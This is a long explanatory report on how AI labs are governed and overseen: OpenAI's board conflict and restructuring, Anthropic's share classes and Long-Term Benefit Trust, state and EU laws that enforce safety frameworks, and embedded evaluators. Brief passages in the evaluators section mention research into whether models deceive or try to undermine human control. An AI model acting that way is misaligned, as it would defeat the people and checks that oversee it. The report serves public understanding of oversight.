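The directors' legal position was sound, and nobody had to challenge it in court. They could dismiss a chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for the next one, and a charity controlling a company with no staff would not have done much for humanity. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". They thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company, but he is still there, and most of the people who shared their worry have left.

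Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter call this the Ben & Jerry's risk. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever shares. Unilever then gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream there permanently, which the directors had tried to prevent.

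Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, though. OpenAI's directors might have kept more of the staff's support if they had explained themselves, so poor preparation may have mattered as much as the legal structure.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had authority over the charity's assets and could have sued to stop it. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. It completed a different restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of it. The attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that included these:

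- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take precautions, including halting the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
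- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes certain major changes.

The second condition is much stricter than Delaware's ordinary rule because it removes the balancing. Under this condition, the invented lab's board could not count the $200 million at all.

The weak point is who would apply it. Gioino reports that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the company's supervisors would be supervising themselves. Fried thinks the present directors are unlikely to do anything drastic, but says a structure has to be judged over decades, with "successors who are not as congenial" in mind. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen any terms that get in the way of selling shares to the public.

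When OpenAI restructured, it also dropped "safely" from the wording of its mission. In Fried's view this matters little, because the attorneys general's conditions still oblige the directors to attend to safety. He is probably right that a specific power to stop a release matters more than one word in the mission statement. But a director in 2040 who wants to know what OpenAI was founded to do may read the mission statement first, and it no longer includes that word.

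### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and was its largest early donor, sued it in 2024. He argued that Altman and others had used his charitable donations to build a business for private gain. Musk was also running a competing AI company, so he had a commercial reason to want OpenAI's restructuring undone.

On May 18, 2026, a federal jury found against Elon Musk because he had sued OpenAI after the legal deadline. The jury concluded that he had known enough about his complaint to sue earlier, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

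Deadlines for lawsuits work poorly when an organization departs from its purpose gradually, though they are needed because memories fade and people must be able to rely on old decisions. A donor who sues after the first small departure has little evidence to show a court, but by the time the change is unmistakable, the deadline may have passed. An attorney general can at least intervene while a change is still a proposal, as the two attorneys general did in 2025.

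### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on November 19. Most buyers got a claim on the company's profits and very little say in running it, because Anthropic has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
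|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
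| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the board is elected, based on the final prospectus. The trust elects four of the seven directors. A general vote elects the other three, and the founders hold a majority of that vote, so the trust and the founders together choose the whole board. The founders' majority doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues more stock, so investors can't outvote them by buying new shares.

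The trust has four seats but limited power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees think a model is too dangerous to release, they can advise the company or replace directors, but they can't stop the release themselves. One of their four seats also carries an extra approval requirement.

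There are five trustee seats, and one was vacant when Anthropic published the prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed indefinitely. They own no shares in Anthropic, so they don't lose money if a launch is delayed.

The trustees have changed much faster than the founders have. Of the five Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Paul Christiano, the only one who had made his career in AI alignment research, left in 2024. The other trustees in late 2026 were the economist Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trust is supposed to preserve the original intent after the founders are gone, but its members could forget that intent even before then.

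An empty seat can also leave a trust without the board majority it has a right to, as happened at Anthropic. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed out on October 7 that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

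### Who can overrule the trust?

The people who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust wanted a way to override it from the beginning. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) lists three ways to change the trust's terms. The trustees and shareholders could agree to a change, the trustees and the board could agree to one until the trust gained its majority on the board, or a supermajority of shareholders could make one without the trustees. The designers described the third route as a failsafe.

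AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the failsafe might make the trust useless. Anthropic had not published the agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large the supermajority was or whether a few big investors could supply it. The criticism still applied in October 2026. loops urged Anthropic to publish the agreement, since the company's charter commits it to the benefit of humanity. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German translation, noted on October 22 that the terms remained undisclosed.

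Four days later, the trust agreement and the founders' agreement were public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists both among the documents that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator. Critics had complained about the secrecy for more than two years, but it ended only because of a sale of shares.

By then the balance of power had changed. Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The Class E shares are at least partly meant to make this possible. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described them as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

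In June, Fried called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because investors could abolish the trust, and that threat would keep the trustees from going too far. After the share sale, the trustees have to worry mainly about the founders and staff. That still restrains them, but it no longer protects investors in the way Fried had in mind.

A similar alliance of founders and employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic has in effect given its own founders and employees a legal way to overrule the trust by vote. This may be wise, because a trust that tried to resist nearly everyone in the company would probably lose anyway, and a vote does less damage than a walkout. But the trust can hold out against the founders only if enough employees side with it.

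It is hard to guess whether they would. Employees know the safety rules better than any trustee, and some joined because of those rules. But most employees also own shares that would gain from a faster launch. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, so a safety researcher who leaves for a rival lab in protest also loses the vote.

### As the founders leave

The company that holds the Class F share began with all seven founders as members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the remaining members decides how to vote the share. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes split the same way as the public's, according to Lichtenberg. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

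| Founders remaining | How many must agree to control 50.1% of the vote |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | The share no longer exists |

The first few departures change little, except that an even number of founders can tie. If six remain and split three to three over a new director, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the public's. A candidate who wins 60 percent of the public's votes also gets 60 percent of the founders', so the public chooses the director.

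As more founders leave, fewer people hold the same power. When three remain, any two of them control the general vote, however little stock they own. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares in Anthropic, which will not reduce their control. It would reduce both what they could personally gain from a reckless launch and what they could lose from bad judgment.

Once only two founders remain, their share disappears after 90 days, and their control ends with it. The general vote passes to the holders of Class A shares, who can then elect three directors. The trust still elects four, because its share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point. More precisely, it would choose most of the directors, and the founders would no longer hold half the votes.

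How soon this might happen depends on how often founders leave. If each had a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than three remained would be about 11 percent after five years and 54 percent after ten. But their departures may well be linked, since all seven had worked at OpenAI and most of them left it within a few months of each other.

So the trust's main test may come in the 2030s, under trustees who haven't been appointed yet and directors who never worked with most of the founders. Ninety days is much too short to teach them why the rules exist. The founders would need to start explaining the rules while they still have the votes to ignore the trust, even though they have the least reason to do so then.

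### Is it a good design?

Anthropic's own account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, argues that ordinary companies are pulled toward profit because shareholders elect the directors and can remove and sue them, and because directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Under the trust, trustees with no money in the company elect a majority of the directors. The founders' share helps prevent a hostile buyer or impatient investors from taking the three remaining seats. The founders and trustees also check each other to some extent, since neither group can fill the board alone.

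Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is the right guardian, because he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, with little that is specific to AI safety. The four trustees are accomplished, but none has made a career of AI safety. The Navy's reactor program requires its director to have technical experience, because a director who can't follow the engineers' arguments has to take someone's word for them. The trustees could hire experts, and an economist may be better than an engineer at resisting a persuasive chief executive. Still, somebody on the trust should be able to tell a real safety test from a saturated one.

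Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The trust chooses directors, but even good directors need an independent source of facts and a way to tell when a model is too dangerous.

Fried's main reservation is that nobody knows whether the design works. He thinks another company might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years, but otherwise he doesn't expect anyone to. He also warns that requiring another group's consent can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who lived through OpenAI's crisis in 2023, did not put guardians over the companies they later founded.

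Anthropic's legal structure seems fairly strong against a takeover by people who never shared the company's purpose, though Anthropic has not yet faced one. It is much weaker against founders who change their minds. In February 2026, when the company gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, the trust already existed and the founders were in charge.

### Companies owned by foundations

Industrial foundations have owned or controlled some European companies under comparable arrangements for more than a century. An industrial foundation is self-governing and has no owners. Its founder writes a charter, and its board votes the foundation's shares to choose the company's directors.

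J. C. Jacobsen started the Carlsberg brewery near Copenhagen in 1847 and created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science. He left the brewery to the foundation when he died in 1887. The foundation's charter says that the brewers should aim for the best possible beer, regardless of immediate profit. Denmark's academy of sciences elects the foundation's board from its own members. In Germany, the physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and gave it his share of the optics company. His statute of 1896 limited managers' pay relative to workers' pay and promised employees pensions and paid holidays.

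In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), the economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often than other companies, borrowed less, and survived longer. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that the ones on the Danish stock exchange performed about as well financially as other listed companies, although nobody with a personal stake controlled them.

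The survival figures probably overstate how much foundation ownership helps a company last. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded. Carlsberg was already 40 years old when its foundation took it over, and a business that has lasted that long is more likely to last another 40 years than one that opened last year. Researchers can compare companies of the same age and size, but they can't easily adjust for everything that makes an owner confident enough to plan for a century.

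The low turnover of managers is also ambiguous. Managers who stay have time to learn why the rules exist and to teach their successors, but they may stay because nobody has a strong reason to dismiss them when they do badly.

Neither measure shows whether a company kept its purpose, which requires looking at what the foundations did with their charters. The Carlsberg Foundation still pays for scientific research, as Jacobsen wanted. In 2007, to let the brewery raise money for a large takeover, the foundation changed a rule that it must own at least 51 percent of the shares, but it kept a majority of the votes. That looks like a sound revision, since the foundation kept the control that the rule was there to protect. It is harder to say whether Carlsberg still puts good beer ahead of immediate profit, and Thomsen's data don't show it.

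Zeiss had a much rougher history. After the Second World War, the Americans took many of its managers and scientists west, and Abbe's charter did not stop the East German authorities from nationalizing the original works in Jena. Two companies called Zeiss then fought over the name for years, and merged only after German reunification. In 2004 the foundation turned its businesses into ordinary stock corporations, which it owns outright and may not sell. Abbe's purpose was still recognizable after these changes.

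Carlsberg and Zeiss are also easier cases than an AI company, because their purposes seldom conflicted with selling the product. Better beer and better lenses bring in customers. A safety purpose matters most when it requires a company not to sell something, and the foundations' long record contains little evidence about such cases.

The Danish foundations have one protection that Anthropic's trust lacks. A foundation's board can rewrite its charter only with the approval of a public authority that gains nothing from the change.

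## Can outsiders hold a company to its earlier promises?

Outsiders can increasingly make an AI company follow its published safety framework, but in the United States they can't stop a new leader from rewriting it. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to explain important changes. New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois from 2028. None of these states requires official approval for a change, whereas Denmark requires it when a foundation rewrites its charter. Outside evaluators have also started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but only with the companies' permission.

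### How a promise becomes a duty

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes. Before 2026, a company that broke a commitment in its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

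A new leader can still change the sentence. If the change is a "material modification", the company has 30 days after making it to publish the new framework and a justification, so the public may not learn of a weaker rule until the company has used it. The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). It also sets no standard for a good justification, so a company might only need to say that its rivals are moving faster.

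The leader cannot abolish the framework, though. It must cover subjects such as the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks from models it uses only internally. But the company chooses where to set those thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely. In the text published by the New York State Senate, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The original, much stricter version allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company's new leader could not have removed that ban by editing the company's framework, because it was in the law itself, but the legislature removed it before the law took effect.

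Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits should help most when a company keeps a rule in writing but no longer follows it, because an auditor can discover, for example, that the testing team stopped testing two years ago. But if a new leader openly weakens the rule, the next audit will measure the company against the weaker version.

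The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to do so. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must keep a safety framework, record how and why they changed it, and send each update, unredacted, to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A new leader could leave the code but would then have to satisfy the AI Office in some other way. The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

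| Law | Could a new leader lawfully weaken the framework? | Highest fine for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes, with a published justification | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, with a published justification | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, framework and audit duties from 2028 | Yes, but an auditor checks compliance every year | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
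| EU AI Act, fines since August 2026 | Only if the company still meets the Act's own requirements | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

The invented lab would lose $200 million by waiting a month to finish its test. An American fine of $1 million is half a percent of that, too little to deter a leader who looks only at the money. It may still matter to a leader who doesn't want a court to find that the company broke its word. If the lab's revenue were $10 billion, the EU could fine it $300 million.

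### Little enforcement so far

The New York law and the main duties in Illinois have not taken effect, and the EU could not fine these companies until August 2026. California's law is the oldest, and its best-known test came from a watchdog group.

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model itself misbehaved, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was complying with the law.

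The Midas Project could not ask a court to decide what the sentence meant, because only the attorney general can sue. New York's law doesn't allow private suits either. Enforcement will depend on whether officials have the time and expertise to pursue such disputes, and a new attorney general could matter as much as a new chief executive.

The state laws may not last. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the New York and California laws possible "prime targets". If a challenge succeeded, frameworks would become voluntary again in those states.

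### Evaluators inside the company

A regulator who reads a company's framework can't easily tell whether staff still follow it, but someone who works beside them has a better chance. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit METR access much like its employees'. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

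OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine human control, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. METR is looking for misbehavior in the company's largest run of trial-and-error training. Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but plans to publish some findings.

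The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Limited to agreed topics | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
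| What the company can have removed | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI may still expand the pilots. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

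The evaluators have ways to expose restrictions on their work. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe the limits on its work as an essential condition of the agreement. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified.

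Companies have less financial influence over outside evaluators than one might expect. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free use of their models. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Without a fee, a company can't threaten to cut one, but it can still refuse access next time, which may worry an evaluator just as much.

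### What METR found, and what readers could check

METR's first large assessment at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of working inside a company. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version stated this with less certainty, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators, but a reader of the public report would not have known that the figure was so close to 2.

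METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based that conclusion on what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

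But outsiders could not check much of METR's reasoning. The work began in August under older terms, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who is now Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details could help other labs speed up, which is a serious safety reason for withholding them, though withholding them also suits Anthropic commercially.

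Evaluators could help a program survive a change of leader, even with redactions. METR has studied these frameworks since 2023, longer than some heads of safety have held their jobs, so it may remember why a company adopted a rule that its new staff find pointless.

### Could a new chief executive send the evaluators home?

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, because the law gives them the right to be there, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A new chief executive could probably end the arrangement, or let it continue while telling staff to be less helpful. Ending it would at least be easy to notice, since METR could tell the public it had lost access.

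At OpenAI, Transluce's pilot finishes in January and Apollo's a couple of months later, so a new leader could just let both lapse.

A company could make such a change harder by describing the evaluators' access in its framework. California and New York already require frameworks to cover the use of outside assessors. If the framework promised METR a permanent team, removing the team would arguably be a material modification, and the new leader would have to justify it publicly. The company would also break the law if it withdrew the access but left the promise on its website. By contrast, from 2028 a new leader who dislikes Illinois's annual audit could hire a different auditor but could not lawfully skip the audit.

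### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

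The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher can have good reasons to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules protect. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages. Whatever happened, colleagues who are unsure what they're allowed to share now have a strong reason to tell METR less.

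OpenAI's agreement with Apollo bars Apollo from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells its evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over its staff's testimony.

### What whistleblower law protects

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a dismissed employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and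 convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

METR is not on SB 53's list of people employees can report to. If Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 probably doesn't protect those conversations, though other employment laws might. It probably doesn't protect the evaluators either, because they are not employees.

The law now requires a company to comply with its framework. No such law existed when OpenAI withheld computing power from its Superalignment team. If a company secretly stops a promised test today, a safety researcher can report it to the attorney general as a violation of the law. But if a new leader openly drops the test and publishes a justification, there may be no violation to report.

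New York's law has no whistleblower section. Illinois's whistleblower protections begin in January 2027 and include confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they protect contractors as well as employees.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Suppose the invented lab's lawyer compares two versions of its promise. One requires a trial with 50 novices in each group before any outsider uses a new model, and the other requires "appropriate testing" before release. If the lab can recruit only 45 novices, it breaks the detailed promise but not the vague one. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vague version, which would leave the lab's successors with a rule that hardly restricts them.

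Many safety claims are already hard to test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that others can "cleanly" verify or falsify. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI also depended on the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. Higher fines could make the problem worse by making precise promises riskier to publish.

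Under SB 53, a company that replaces a detailed promise with a vague one may have to justify the change. This gives some protection to the details that companies have already published, but does much less to encourage new ones. New York tries to encourage them by requiring companies to describe their thresholds and safeguards "in detail", though its officials will have to decide how much detail is enough. The EU's approach is stronger, because a framework too vague to show that the company is controlling its risks may not satisfy the AI Act.

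Companies can also hide a weakened commitment in a long revision. Zhu found that companies' own accounts did not identify most material changes. Neither California nor New York explicitly requires a list of changes, but New York's new AI office can demand more information, so it could require companies to publish each old commitment beside its replacement, with a separate reason for every change.
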